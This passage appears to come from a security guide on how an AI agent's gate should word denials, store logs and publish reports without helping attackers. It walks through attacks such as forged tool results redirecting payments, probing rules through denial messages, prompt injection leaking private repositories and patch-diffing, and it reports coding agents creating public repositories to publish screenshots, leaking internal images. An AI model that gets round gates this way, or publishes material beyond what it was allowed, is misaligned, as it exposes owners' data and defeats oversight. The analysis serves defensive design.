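*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that the earlier experiments left out, a language model that reads every denial message and then rewrites its next attempt. The attacker can alter both the user's messages to the agent and the results the agent's tools return.

One of their examples shows how a helpful message can go wrong. A user asks an agent to read a letter from the landlord and adjust the monthly rent payment. The letter raises the rent by €100, but an attacker has added a new bank account to it. The agent proposes to pay the higher rent into the attacker's account, and the gate denies the call. Man and colleagues compare three possible messages:

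- A fixed message explains only that the request can't go ahead as it stands. The agent gives up, and the rent stays at the old amount.
- A detailed message explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records. The attacker forges another record in the next tool result, and the payment goes through.
- A message based on the user's request explains that it covers the amount but not the recipient, and describes the previous rent payment. The agent corrects the call and pays the landlord the new rent.

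The detailed message fails because it contains a condition that the attacker can satisfy. With the message based on the request, the attacker has nothing to forge, because the gate keeps a protected copy of what the user asked for. Man and colleagues ran a version of this task five times with each kind of message. The agent completed the rent increase in four of the runs with messages based on the request and in none of the runs with the fixed message.

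They then compared messages across 474 tasks in which an attacker tries to redirect an honest user's agent. The attacker had five attempts at each task and succeeded if any of them worked.

| Version of the gate | Successful attacks | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation, without training | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation and decisions, after training | 31.1% | 68.4% |

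When a gate explained its denials without being trained to do so, attack success rose by 9 points and task completion by only 1.5. Its instructions already prohibited revealing how it detects attacks or suggesting a fix that an attacker could satisfy just by claiming something. The explanations still helped attackers more than they helped the agent, so an owner can't rely on telling a model to be careful about what it explains.

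In training, the attacker and the gate each repeatedly revised a set of written guidelines after seeing what had worked. This recovered most of the lost security, and task completion was about 10 points higher than with the fixed message. However, training changed the gate's decisions as well as its wording, so the table can't show how much the wording contributed.

The best evidence that an explanation can help the agent without helping an attacker comes from a separate comparison in which a stronger model ran the gate. With the trained decisions and a fixed message, the agent completed 60.1% of tasks and the attacker succeeded in 22.6%. Adding the trained messages raised completion to 86.1% and left attack success almost unchanged at 22.1%.

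Man and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might produce better or worse guidelines. The 9-point rise doesn't depend on training, because it is the difference between two untrained versions. An attacker who spent longer studying the finished gate might also find weaknesses that their attacker missed.

One of the trained guidelines covers confidential lists, such as the destinations an agent may send money to. The denial message may say that the destination the user supplied isn't approved, but it must not name, count or describe the approved ones, or comment on other possible destinations. Each denial then reveals the status of only one destination, but an attacker can still test destinations one at a time, so the owner also needs to limit the number of attempts.

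The gate in these experiments also relies on an honest user's request. The project agent acts on reports from strangers, so it can't treat a report as an authorised request. The equivalent for this agent is the maintainers' standing instruction to read reports, run the tests and comment, which a stranger can't change by writing a more persuasive report. After a denied read, a message could tell the agent that its task covers running the tests but not opening that file.

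### Hiding denials from the model

A more drastic solution is to hide the denial from the model. In *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026), the model writes a plan of tool calls and separate software carries it out. A gate checks each call as the software reaches it. If the gate blocks a call, the model later sees only that the step failed. It gets the same kind of notice when a website is down, so it can't tell a block from an ordinary error.

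KAIJU can also send a proposed call to an outside service for clearance. In the paper's example, the service refuses to let a drone enter a zone and tells the gate that the zone is outside the drone's authorised airspace. Only the gate receives this reason, so it can record detailed reasons without an attacker being able to extract them from the model.

Guerin and Guerin argue that this removes the attacker's chance to probe the rules through the model. It does conceal the wording of the rules, but an attacker can still detect blocks, because a fixed rule blocks the same call every time, while ordinary errors are intermittent. If one call in ten fails for ordinary reasons, three independent failures in a row would happen only once in a thousand tries. A stranger who files the same request three times and sees it fail each time can therefore be fairly confident that a rule is responsible.

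The design also has drawbacks for honest users. After a failure, KAIJU asks a model for a different way to do the same job, such as another tool or other arguments. That makes sense when a website is down, but if the gate has blocked the call, the system may keep trying other ways to do something it isn't allowed to do, and one of them might work if the rules have a gap. A user who is told only that a step failed may also spend time trying to fix a tool that works.

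Guerin and Guerin tested speed and accuracy on questions that needed web searches and calculations. They did not run attacks or measure what someone could infer from a session, so their claim about probing is based on the design.

### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways to respond to a denial. Silence here means the agent gets no notice. The fourth design gives the agent a generic message and sends the reason separately to someone entitled to know it.

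| Design | Effect on the agent's work | What an outsider can learn | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reason | Best completion in Ma and colleagues' test, 42 of 70 | The rule, and sometimes a condition to satisfy; 9 points more successful attacks when Man and colleagues' attacker read untrained explanations | The owner must review every reason as if it were public |
| Generic message | 37 of 70; the agent may drop a task it could have finished | That the action did not happen, and by repetition that a rule blocks it | Users may ask maintainers for the reason |
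| Silence | 35 of 70; the most repeated denials | The same, from a missing result or comment | The agent may not know whether the action happened |
| Generic message, with the reason sent to an authorised person | Probably the same as a generic message until the person acts | The same, plus anything the person's reaction reveals | Someone has to read the reasons and respond |

Silence is a poor option because it reveals almost as much to an outsider as a generic message does, and an agent that can't tell whether an email went out may send it again. The choice among the other three options depends on who can see what the agent sees.

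A denial can give the full reason when everyone who can read the reason is allowed to know it and the agent has no way to send it to anyone else. A developer who runs a coding agent on their own computer can already look up the rules, so hiding them would only waste the developer's time. But if the agent reads strangers' text and can post or send anything outside, the owner should give it no more detail than an outsider would get.

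The project agent reads reports from strangers and posts publicly, so a generic message is safer for it. Sending the reason to a maintainer recovers most of what the generic message loses, as long as the maintainer has time to act on it. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a system with a similar handover, which gives the agent feedback and lets it retry a limited number of times. If the agent still can't make an acceptable call, the system blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the whole session and all the feedback. The project agent's version would withhold the detailed feedback from the agent during the retries.

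The retry limit also keeps the number of alerts manageable, because the maintainer gets only one alert for each report that the agent could not finish. If every blocked call sent an alert, 50 reports a week would produce about 35 alerts at the rate in Sankar and colleagues' experiment, which was about seven blocked calls for every ten sessions. A maintainer who gets that many will soon stop reading them, and a stranger could add to them by deliberately filing reports that trigger denials.

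The harness, not the agent, should choose who receives the reason for a denial. It can send the reason to an address the maintainers set in advance, so a comment claiming to come from a maintainer can't redirect it. The maintainers also need to control who can read the stored reasons, as with the rest of the log. If a maintainer types an explanation when refusing an action, the harness should store it in the same private record and give the agent only the generic message.

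### Messages for the project agent

A generic message can still be helpful. The maintainers can explain a denial freely when the reason is public or concerns something the contributor can check and change. They should withhold the reason when it describes a private rule, a file's existence or the state of a defence. The table shows some messages for the project agent.

| What happened | Public comment | Private notice to the maintainers |
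|---|---|---|
| The report attaches a file over the published size limit | "The attachment is larger than 10 MB. Please post a smaller one." | None needed |
| The report asks for a command the agent may not run | "I can only run this project's tests. A maintainer can help with anything else." | The command, if the same account asks again |
| The agent tried to open a file in the credentials folder | "I couldn't use one of the files mentioned here. I ran the tests, and the results are below." | The path, the rule and the report |
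| The agent tried to open a file that doesn't exist | "I couldn't use one of the files mentioned here. I ran the tests, and the results are below." | None needed |
| The injection detector blocked the report | "A maintainer needs to look at this report." | The score and the text that caused it |

The comments about the two files are identical, so a stranger can't use them to tell a protected file from a missing one. The harness should write these comments from fixed templates, because the model might call the protected file "restricted" and the missing one "unavailable", which would reveal the difference.

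The contributor mainly wants to know how to get the command run, and the comment about the command answers that without listing the other commands on the gate's list. The maintainers should avoid an answer such as "that command isn't on the approved list, but similar ones are", because it invites a stranger to look for those commands.

The comment after a detector block is harder to get right. If the harness uses it only for reports that the detector blocks, strangers will soon learn what it means. The maintainers can use the same words whenever the agent fails to finish a report, for example because the test computer is down, but this hides the detector well only if such failures are common. If the detector blocks nine reports for every one that fails for another reason, a stranger who sees the comment can be 90% sure that the detector was responsible. The maintainers could also pick some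 ordinary reports at random, send them for human review and post the same comment on them. One such review for every detector block would reduce the stranger's certainty to about 50%, but a maintainer would have twice as many reports to read, and a stranger could still identify the detector by filing the same text repeatedly.

Timing can also reveal what the careful wording hides. The detector checks a report before the agent reads it, so a template posted immediately would arrive well before the comments on reports that the agent spent ten minutes trying to test. The harness can hide most of this difference by posting all of these comments at a fixed time, such as on the hour, which delays replies to honest contributors by an hour at most.

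## Keeping useful logs without exposing the defences

When the gate stops the project agent from opening a protected file, the public comment leaves out the path and the rule, but the harness logs both because the maintainers need them to tell a confused contributor from an attacker. A stranger who obtains a copy of the log can therefore learn these details without probing the agent.

### What investigators need

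An owner who logged very little to avoid this risk would struggle to investigate an attack. In 2024 the security company Permiso investigated intruders who were using stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victims' expense. According to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024), the default logs left out prompts and answers, and none of the victims had turned on fuller logging, so they couldn't see what the intruders were doing. Permiso then leaked its own test key with full logging on. Someone found it within minutes, and over two days the log showed more than 75,000 successful requests, almost all for sexual role play.

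For the project agent, investigators would need to know who asked, which call the agent made, which rule governed the call and what happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log that covers these points with eight fields for each action, but each field is also useful to an attacker.

| Field | Use to an investigator | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
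| Intent: the tool and arguments the model proposed | Shows whether the model obeyed a planted instruction | Shows which wording worked on the model |
| Policy evaluation: the checks, their verdicts and the policy version | Identifies the rule that allowed or denied the call | Gives the rules, and the calls that pass them |
| Human approval: who approved, what they saw and when | Shows whether a person agreed to the action | Identifies whom to deceive, and at what hour |
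| Execution: the command as it ran | Shows whether the harness ran what the person approved | Gives working commands, file paths and internal addresses |
| Effects: the result, change or error | Measures the damage | Gives file contents and the versions of old software |
| Context: the sources the agent had read, and where it was running | Traces a malicious instruction to its source | Shows which sources the agent reads before it acts |
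| Code: the versions of the agent, tools and add-ons | Reveals an altered or faulty add-on | Shows which published flaws apply |
| Delegation: which agent asked, and with what authority | Finds where a chain of requests began | Shows a route to an agent with wider permissions |

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because the supplier's contract may forbid customers from logging it.

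Storing log data in separate fields makes it much easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for the gate's decisions returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. The researchers planted the failures and chose the questions themselves, so the difference would probably be smaller in a real investigation. An intruder could also use the fields to list every denial and the rule behind it in one search.

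### Records of approvals

Approval records need particular care because they show how people decide, which may not be written down anywhere else. Suppose the project adds a release agent that prepares new versions. The project agent can ask it to include a fix, and a maintainer must approve. Over a month, the log shows that maintainers approved fixes of 12, 30 and 48 lines within ten seconds, but took hours over fixes of 55 and 90 lines and asked questions about both. Even though no rule mentions 50 lines, an attacker who reads these records would learn to keep a malicious change below that length.

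*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* explains that a workflow with five agents can turn one operation into five approval requests, and that reviewers who get too many start approving them without looking. Attackers can then send a dangerous request at a busy time. When several reviewers share the work, each may assume that another will catch the problem. An attacker who can read the log can see which reviewers answer fastest, when requests pile up, and which requests pass between agents without reaching a person.

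Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers. With a two-hour limit, a request sent at 5 p.m. on Friday takes effect at 7 p.m., 62 hours before anyone returns at 9 a.m. on Monday. Approval screens also simplify actions, so a button marked "Update customer record" may trigger a direct change to a live database. A log that stores both the words on the screen and the command that ran would show an attacker which harmless-sounding buttons trigger powerful actions.

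The paper's list of threats began with suggestions from an AI model, which an expert then reviewed, so it shows what attackers could do, not how often they do it. Even so, the remedies take little effort. The maintainers can make unanswered requests fail, show the reviewer the actual command, and require a second approver for every release, so that an attacker gains less from the records. They can store details that are still sensitive, such as reviewers' names, response times and comments, apart from the main log and let fewer people read them.

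### Build logs and public comments

A build log is the output that a computer records while it assembles and tests a program. Public projects often let anyone read their build logs, so a tool that prints its settings at startup can make those settings public. Logs that only users of a service can reach may also leak information. Expert Insights' *AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your GitHub Tokens* reports that researchers at BeyondTrust found GitHub access tokens in a coding agent's task history and in the logs of the isolated environment where it ran. They then found a way to collect tokens from many users automatically.

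An agent's comments can leak the same material. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the security company Noma Labs filed a politely worded issue that led GitHub's Agentic Workflows to read a private repository (a project's stored files) and paste its contents into a public comment. The safest protection is to give the project agent no access to private material, including its own log, in any session where it reads strangers' text.

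### Files that agents publish to finish a task

Agents can also publish internal material when nobody is attacking them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint project of the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) note that agents can expose sensitive information while carrying out harmless requests, but that much earlier research concentrated on attacks.

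*PixelLeak*, a report by the security company Glow, describes a large leak that came to light in September 2026, in which more than 900 public GitHub repositories contained over 13,000 internal images from more than 300 organisations (343, according to TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*). Each case Glow investigated began when a developer asked an agent to prove that a visual change worked, and the reviewers needed before-and-after pictures.

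GitHub let people attach pictures to a pull request in a web browser, but the agents used a command-line tool that couldn't. Glow reproduced the problem with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model, using a version of the game Minesweeper. The agent explained that GitHub fetches images without logging in, so pictures from a private repository would appear broken to reviewers. It was also trying not to add files to the project, so it created a public repository and put the screenshots there. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) adds that agents typically tried a private repository in the developer's personal account first, and chose a public one when the upload failed or the reviewers couldn't open it.

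At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the images included a utility company's billing records. At a financial firm, they showed the internal treasury console, and two recordings showed the screens used to move money. Such recordings can reveal security state even if they contain no password, because they show an outsider the steps and checks a payment goes through.

The practice also spread between agents. At one software vendor, agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a reusable set of instructions, and they then uploaded over a thousand images and recordings. In about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for reviewers.

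Security teams had little chance of noticing the images, because in 93% of cases they were in repositories under employees' own usernames, outside the company's GitHub account. Automated scanners read text, so they missed what the images showed. Mynavi News points out that Glow has not explained how it found or counted the images, or whether outsiders took any. The total is therefore hard to check, though Glow believes it missed some organisations.

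On 1 September GitHub added picture attachments to its command-line tool, which removes the original reason for the workaround wherever the feature is available. The feature doesn't work on the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers. Glow also advises companies to stop agents from working unattended and to let the security team control that setting, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026). A person who approves every step may still approve a new repository without checking it carefully, so a rule that blocks the creation of public repositories is more dependable. The agent also needs a private place to store its evidence, or it may look for another way around the rule.

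### Prompts in other companies' hands

An agent that uses a hosted model sends its working material to the company that runs the model, and sometimes through other companies on the way. Security Arsenal describes a researcher who put a fake model service on the internet as a trap. Directories of free services listed it, and a real coding agent connected. The request contained the conversation so far, a list of files, the folder paths and every tool the agent could run on the developer's computer. An agent that connects to such a service sends much of its security state to whoever runs it.

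Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, tested what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. From July to November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing canaries, which are fake credentials and web links. Each canary existed in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have obtained that prompt.

The canaries exposed break-ins at three AI providers. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that thieves took about 200 fake Amazon cloud keys in the largest case, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July and that none of the providers knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. The providers had handled real customers' prompts alongside the fake ones, so the thieves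 almost certainly copied those too.

Resellers on a marketplace for AI services could view and keep customers' prompts through its ordinary logging features, without breaking in. Some prompts sent to US providers ended up with Chinese AI organisations, and one link appeared in a company's internal chat in China. Several providers seemed to ignore customers' privacy settings, including "zero data retention", which is meant to stop a provider from storing prompts. According to Moore, a privacy setting binds only the first company that receives the prompt.

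Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many providers, removed three of them. It also took 125 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) off its zero-retention list until they pass checks, and adopted its own canary tests.

The study probably understates the problem, because a canary reveals a reader only if the reader uses it. It would not detect someone who copied a prompt to study the agent's tools and rules. A filter that removes credentials from prompts would not protect information about those tools and rules either. The maintainers should therefore choose their provider by name, check where requests actually go, and send only the instructions and tool descriptions that the model needs. They can also add a canary to the project agent's prompts as an alarm,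 but someone could still read the prompts without triggering it.

### How the Agent Flight Recorder works

The maintainers may also have to show their log to someone who doesn't trust them, such as a company that blames the agent for a bad release. That person needs proof that nobody altered the log, but shouldn't see all of it. The Agent Flight Recorder is designed for this and relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and any change gives a different one.

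1. For each action, the recorder writes the eight fields, called the payload, and a short record. The record holds an event number, the payload's hash, the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity.
2. Each record also holds the hash of the record before it. If an intruder edits record 5, its hash no longer matches the one in record 6.
3. After a fixed number of events, 100 in the main tests, the recorder hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one remains. This last hash is the Merkle root. An auditor can confirm that a record belongs to the batch with seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 records.
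4. The recorder joins the batch's root, Mₜ, to the result for the previous batch and hashes them together: Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁). It publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite.
5. The recorder encrypts each payload with its own key. It derives a batch key from one master secret, Kₜ = HKDF(master, batch number), and an event key from the batch key, kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event number). HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from an event key to the batch key.

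An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three event keys, decrypts the matching payloads, and checks that their hashes agree with the records. The keys reveal nothing about the other 997 payloads.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, but missed changes to the last event because no later record held its hash. Adding the Merkle root caught those too. An intruder could still write a second, internally consistent history, which only the published hashes exposed. The recorder added about 48 millionths of a second per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain. The researchers think a hash chain is enough for purely internal checks if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite, and the project's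 volunteers could start with that.

The log can prove that its entries are unaltered, but not that they are complete or true. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and an intruder who takes control of the computer can write false ones from then on.

The privacy protection also has a stated limit, since it works only when the owner chooses which event keys to hand over. If a court forces the owner to surrender a batch key, the recipient can derive the keys to all 100 events in the batch. The master secret would open every batch, whether a court obtained it or a thief stole it. The owner could instead give each event an independent random key, so that no key opens more than one payload, but a court could still demand all the keys. The only payloads certain to stay closed are those whose keys the owner has already destroyed.

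### What encryption leaves visible

The recorder encrypts the payloads but not the records, so someone with a copy of the log and no keys can still see how many actions the agent took, when, and with which tools. Suppose a stranger submits a report that lists 12 protected files, and the records show three attempts to open a file and then nothing. The stranger can guess that the harness stops after three denials. If the log also records when someone opens it, the times could reveal, for example, that a maintainer reads it only on Mondays.

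The size of encrypted data can also reveal its contents. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes a 2024 attack on encrypted chats with AI assistants. The services sent each token separately, so an eavesdropper could work out its length from the size of the message. Under ideal conditions, the attack could reconstruct 29% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 55%. One remedy was padding, which adds filler to hide the real length. Encrypted logs have the same weakness, since a denied request takes up less space than a file's contents. Maintainers can pad every payload to one of a few standard sizes.

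Hashes can leak information too. Nobody can reverse a good hash function, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. If a log stores the hash of the injection detector's score, a stranger can find the score by hashing all 100 possible values. A hash of the whole payload is harder to match because every detail of the guess has to be right. But the person who filed the report knows its text, and may be able to work out everything else except the rule number and the score. With 50 rules and 100 scores, that leaves only 5,000 combinations, which a laptop can check in less than a second.

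Bindschaedler and colleagues' claim that checking a record without its payload "reveals nothing about the event's content" is true only if nobody can guess the content. The maintainers can fix this by adding a long random number to each payload before hashing it, and encrypting the number with the payload. A stranger would have to guess the number too, while an auditor with the event key can read it. Using one secret key for all the hashes would also stop strangers from testing guesses, but an auditor who needed that key to check one event could test guesses about the others.

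### One log entry for three readers

Suppose a stranger's report, number 412, leads the project agent to try to open a file in the credentials folder. The gate denies the call, and the agent runs the tests as usual. The maintainers could prepare three versions of the log entry.

| | Security team | Outside auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Report 412, its author's account, and the account's two earlier reports | Report 412 | Report 412 |
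| Time | Tuesday, 14:07:32 | Tuesday, 14:07:32 | 15:00, when the comment appears |
| Call | Open `credentials/npm-token` | Open a file in the credentials folder | Nothing |
| Rule | Rule 7, policy version 31 | Rule 7 and its text, policy version 31 | Nothing |
| Result | Denied before the harness touched the disk | Denied | "I couldn't use one of the files mentioned here. I ran the tests, and the results are below." |
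| Detector | Score 71, threshold 80 | The detector checked the report and let it through | Nothing |
| Follow-up | A maintainer read the notice on Thursday at 9:10 | A maintainer read the notice within the promised three days | Nothing |

The auditor's version keeps the rule because the auditor has to judge whether the gate followed its rules. It omits the file's name, the score and the hour the maintainer responded, because none of them affects that judgement and the auditor's own storage could leak. Hiding the author's name would be pointless, since anyone can find it by looking up report 412.

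The public version contains only the comment. It has no gaps marked "removed", which would show that something sensitive had happened.

The Flight Recorder can't currently produce the auditor's version, because an event key opens the whole payload. The auditor couldn't check a summary written by the maintainers against the stored hash. The maintainers could instead give each field its own key and random number, hash the fields separately, and hash those results together. The auditor would receive the keys for some fields and only the hashes of the others, and could still confirm that they all belong to the original entry. This works only if the payload stores the folder separately from the file name, and the detector's verdict separately from its score.

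### Retention, access and default visibility

Maintainers may need logs from months earlier. Providers in the Dragos study took up to four months to notice break-ins, and a company that took that long but deleted its records after 30 days could not have traced how the break-in began. But keeping payloads longer also gives a thief more to read. The project could keep the short records for a year and payloads for six months, or longer if they belong to a report under investigation. It should remove credentials before writing to the logs so that they aren't stored.

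Destroying a key is a convenient way to delete every copy of a payload at once, including backups. In the Flight Recorder, deleting an event key achieves nothing while the owner has the batch key, which can recreate it, and the master secret can likewise recreate a deleted batch key. An owner who wants to delete old payloads this way should use a new random key for each month and destroy it when that month's retention period ends. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't promise that this satisfies privacy law, which may also apply to the unencrypted records.

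The maintainers should let the harness add log entries but not read or change existing ones, and the agent should have no access to the log. A maintainer investigating a report can open that report's entries without opening the approval records. The maintainers should also record who reads the log and keep those records apart from the ones an auditor sees. They could also put a decoy key in one of the payloads.

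Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with AI coding tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive company data. Their owners may not have known that the items were public. Anything the project agent creates should therefore be private by default, and the gate should deny any call that would make it public. The fixed comment is the exception, but its test results should be limited to which tests passed and failed. The full output, which includes the version numbers of old libraries, should stay in the private log.

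## Writing public reports, patch notes and incident notices

The maintainers can keep the project agent's log private, but they sometimes have to write about the agent's security in public. Users want to know how the maintainers protect the agent, what each update changes and what happened when something went wrong, but attackers read the same pages. The maintainers can choose every sentence on these pages with a particular reader in mind, an advantage they lack with denials and logs.

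### What each reader needs

| Reader | What they have to decide | What they can use | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer or user | Whether to rely on the system, and what to change now | The threats the owner has covered and those left to the customer; safe versions; steps to take | The gate's full rules; the detector's threshold |
| Defender of a similar system | Whether their own system has the same flaw | The kind of flaw, the affected component, signs of an attack | A working attack; the state of the owner's other defences |
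| Regulator | Whether the owner met a legal duty | Dates, number of people affected, evidence for each claim | Public release of that evidence, since the owner can send it privately |
| Researcher | Whether the owner's claims are true | Test methods, error rates, and where to report a fault | Live keys and the settings of the running system |

Defenders of similar systems are the hardest readers to write for, because any detail that helps them know where to look also helps an attacker. Customers are easier to write for because they mostly need to know what to do, and an attacker gains little from an instruction like "install version 3.2".

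### The argument for publishing threat models

A threat model is a document listing what could go wrong with a product and what its designers have done about it. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) urges makers of software and hardware to release theirs.

1. Customers build systems from many components and need to know what each one protects against. Misunderstandings about who guards a boundary are a common source of weakness.
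2. Customers can't easily work this out alone. Even with the full source code, an analyst has to guess which threats the designers expected, and some protections, such as operating procedures, aren't in the code.
3. Many makers have already written a threat model, so publishing it costs little. Makers of medical devices, for example, already submit theirs to US regulators.
4. Publication seldom helps attackers, because a threat model explains how the maker secured the product, not how to break it. If publishing looks dangerous, the product probably has an unrepaired flaw, and the maker should repair it.
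5. Makers should therefore publish their threat models after removing private details.

Kohnfelder and Shostack cite as precedents the threat models of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, and SecureDrop, which journalists use to receive anonymous documents. They also cite the document on risks that Apple and Google published for their COVID exposure alerts. Many objections to those alerts concerned designs that critics had only imagined, and the document gave them the real design to argue about. Kohnfelder and Shostack drew these examples from experience, not a formal survey, and leave measuring the effects to later research.

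The argument depends mostly on the claim that publication seldom helps attackers. Kohnfelder and Shostack support it with the example of the Iranian nuclear plant at Natanz, where heavy secrecy did not stop the Stuxnet malware, and conclude that dedicated attackers "create their own roadmaps". That may be true of a state with years to prepare, but the project's maintainers can't infer much from it about a stranger with a free afternoon, who might well give up without a roadmap.

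They also reject the compromise of publishing the threats but hiding the mitigations (the measures taken against them). If customers see only a list of threats marked "covered", they have to trust the maker, and nobody can judge the quality of the work. They recommend keeping fully mitigated threats in the document for the same reason, though a maker can drop a threat that no longer exists because the designers removed the feature. A maker with a valuable secret can still write "Our trade secret X defends against Y" and let customers decide whether that is enough.

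Before publication, someone should remove employees' names, internal links, bug-tracker references and trade secrets, then add any context that outsiders now lack. A final reader should read the draft as an attacker would. Kohnfelder and Shostack warn that leaving out a real, unmitigated threat gives attackers a good hint, because a careful reader will notice what is missing. Leaving out a mitigated threat is safer, but it can make the maker look careless.

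### A defence that weakens when known

The project agent's injection detector is a good test of this argument. Suppose the maintainers' threat model names the detector, which is free to download. Anyone who reads the name can then practise evading it on a private copy. The maintainers have no flaw to repair, since any detector that scores text will pass some harmful text. The name is also a design choice rather than a stray detail, so scrubbing might miss it, and replacing the detector could take weeks.

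A fact that helps attackers doesn't always point to something the owner should fix. Kohnfelder and Shostack come close to conceding this when they discuss banknotes. Printers include secret features for spotting forgeries, and people know that these features exist but not what they are. The notes are also hard to forge for other reasons, so the secrecy adds to a defence that would still work without it.

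The maintainers can write their entry in the same way:

> Threat: a bug report contains instructions meant to take over the agent. Mitigation: we screen reports before the agent reads them. Screening misses some attacks, so the agent has no access to publishing keys and cannot change the project's code.

This tells a customer what would happen if screening failed, which matters more than the detector's name. The maintainers can add the share of attacks that the detector missed in tests, provided the testers could reword their attacks after each failure. A figure from fixed attacks would look better but would be misleading. If the maintainers can't truthfully write the last sentence of the entry, Kohnfelder and Shostack's advice applies, because keeping the name secret was protecting a weakness. The maintainers should then give the agent less access.

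### What each patch showed Novee

A patch may reveal more than a threat model because it shows how a defence is changing, while a threat model describes a design that changes slowly. In 2026 Elad Meged of the security company Novee attacked the coding agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run, in their default configurations, on their own public GitHub projects. Each agent reads text from strangers, as the project agent does.

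According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged reported several findings to Anthropic, which patched each one. "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved," Meged said, and the team used that to decide where to look next. In the last round they could still recover secrets despite all the earlier fixes. Meged did not think the fixes were careless, since each closed its intended hole. The problem was how the harness combined decisions. One part approved a command because it looked safe, another published the output by default, and neither checked their combined effect.

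Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that the vendors responded differently. Anthropic released several patches, paid a bounty in each round, and eventually gave the problem an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Google rated its flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed how its agent decides what to trust when it runs unattended. In OpenAI's workflow, one stage could alter a file of standing instructions that the next stage would obey. OpenAI separated the stages and documented that the file is untrusted input. Novee warned that other organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed.

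Meged praised Google for calling its change an "Update to the Trust Model", which names the underlying problem. Paying a bounty for each finding can hide that problem, because the vendor closes one report after another without fixing the weakness they share.

This is one researcher's account, and Meged's team had an advantage over most readers of a patch. They had found each flaw themselves, so they knew exactly which change to look at, while a stranger would first have to find it among the others in the release. Strangers can do this, though, and AI models make it easier. Microsoft describes how its researchers found a separate flaw in the same Anthropic product. They first had a model probe the agent from outside for an hour and found nothing. They then gave the model the program's code, including parts that Anthropic had scrambled to make them hard to read, and found the flaw by working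 through it with the model.

### Delay, grouping and fixing the class

Vague patch notes therefore hide little from anyone who has both the old and new versions of a program. They mostly keep information from honest users, who don't compare code. Publishers have better ways to limit what a patch reveals.

A publisher can release the fix first and explain the flaw later. Microsoft reported its finding on 29 April 2026, Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May, and Microsoft published the details in June. The right delay depends on how fast users update. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's notice, explains that projects using the agent through GitHub get the newest version automatically unless the owner has pinned a specific version. Projects with a pinned version need the extra time and a clear instruction to upgrade, or the delay only postpones the danger. Defenders of similar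 systems can't check for the flaw until the details are out, so the publisher should announce a date for releasing them and keep to it.

Grouping fixes helps when several flaws are similar. Suppose the supplier of the project's harness learns that an agent can open a file it shouldn't, and a search finds three more files with the same problem. If the supplier fixes one each week, the first patch shows attackers what kind of flaw to look for while the other three stay open for one, two and three weeks, a combined six weeks of exposure. A single release with all four fixes avoids this, but it leaves the first flaw open until the others are ready. The supplier should accept that delay only if nobody is using the first flaw yet. Four separate notices on the same day would be a poor substitute, given the evidence that attackers do best when defenders have many flaws to deal with at once.

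Neither measure helps for long if another flaw of the same kind remains. Meged recommends that the harness check trust again whenever it uses something, instead of relying on an earlier label such as "read-only". Microsoft's simpler rule for the whole workflow is that an agent should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. The project agent reads strangers' reports and posts in public, so it must not be able to reach secrets. If the maintainers only add one more file to the gate's list, an attacker who reads the change can learn to try other files, whereas removing every key from the agent's reach leaves no keys to steal through it.

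A fix of that size often breaks something for honest users, who then need an explanation. Google's notice states how the agent used to behave, how it behaves now and which versions contain the change. It warns that some automated workflows will fail until their owners adjust them, and gives separate instructions for projects that handle trusted and untrusted input. Attackers learn from it that older versions are weak, but customers couldn't have repaired their workflows without it. The harness supplier in the example might write:

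> Version 3.2 limits which files the agent can open when it runs unattended. Please install it today. If your tests need a settings file, add it to the approved list first, or they will fail. We will explain the flaw on 1 July.

### What the law allows publishers to withhold

Volunteers can largely decide what to publish about their agent. Large AI developers and companies listed on US stock exchanges have less choice, though the main rules all allow some secrecy about defences.

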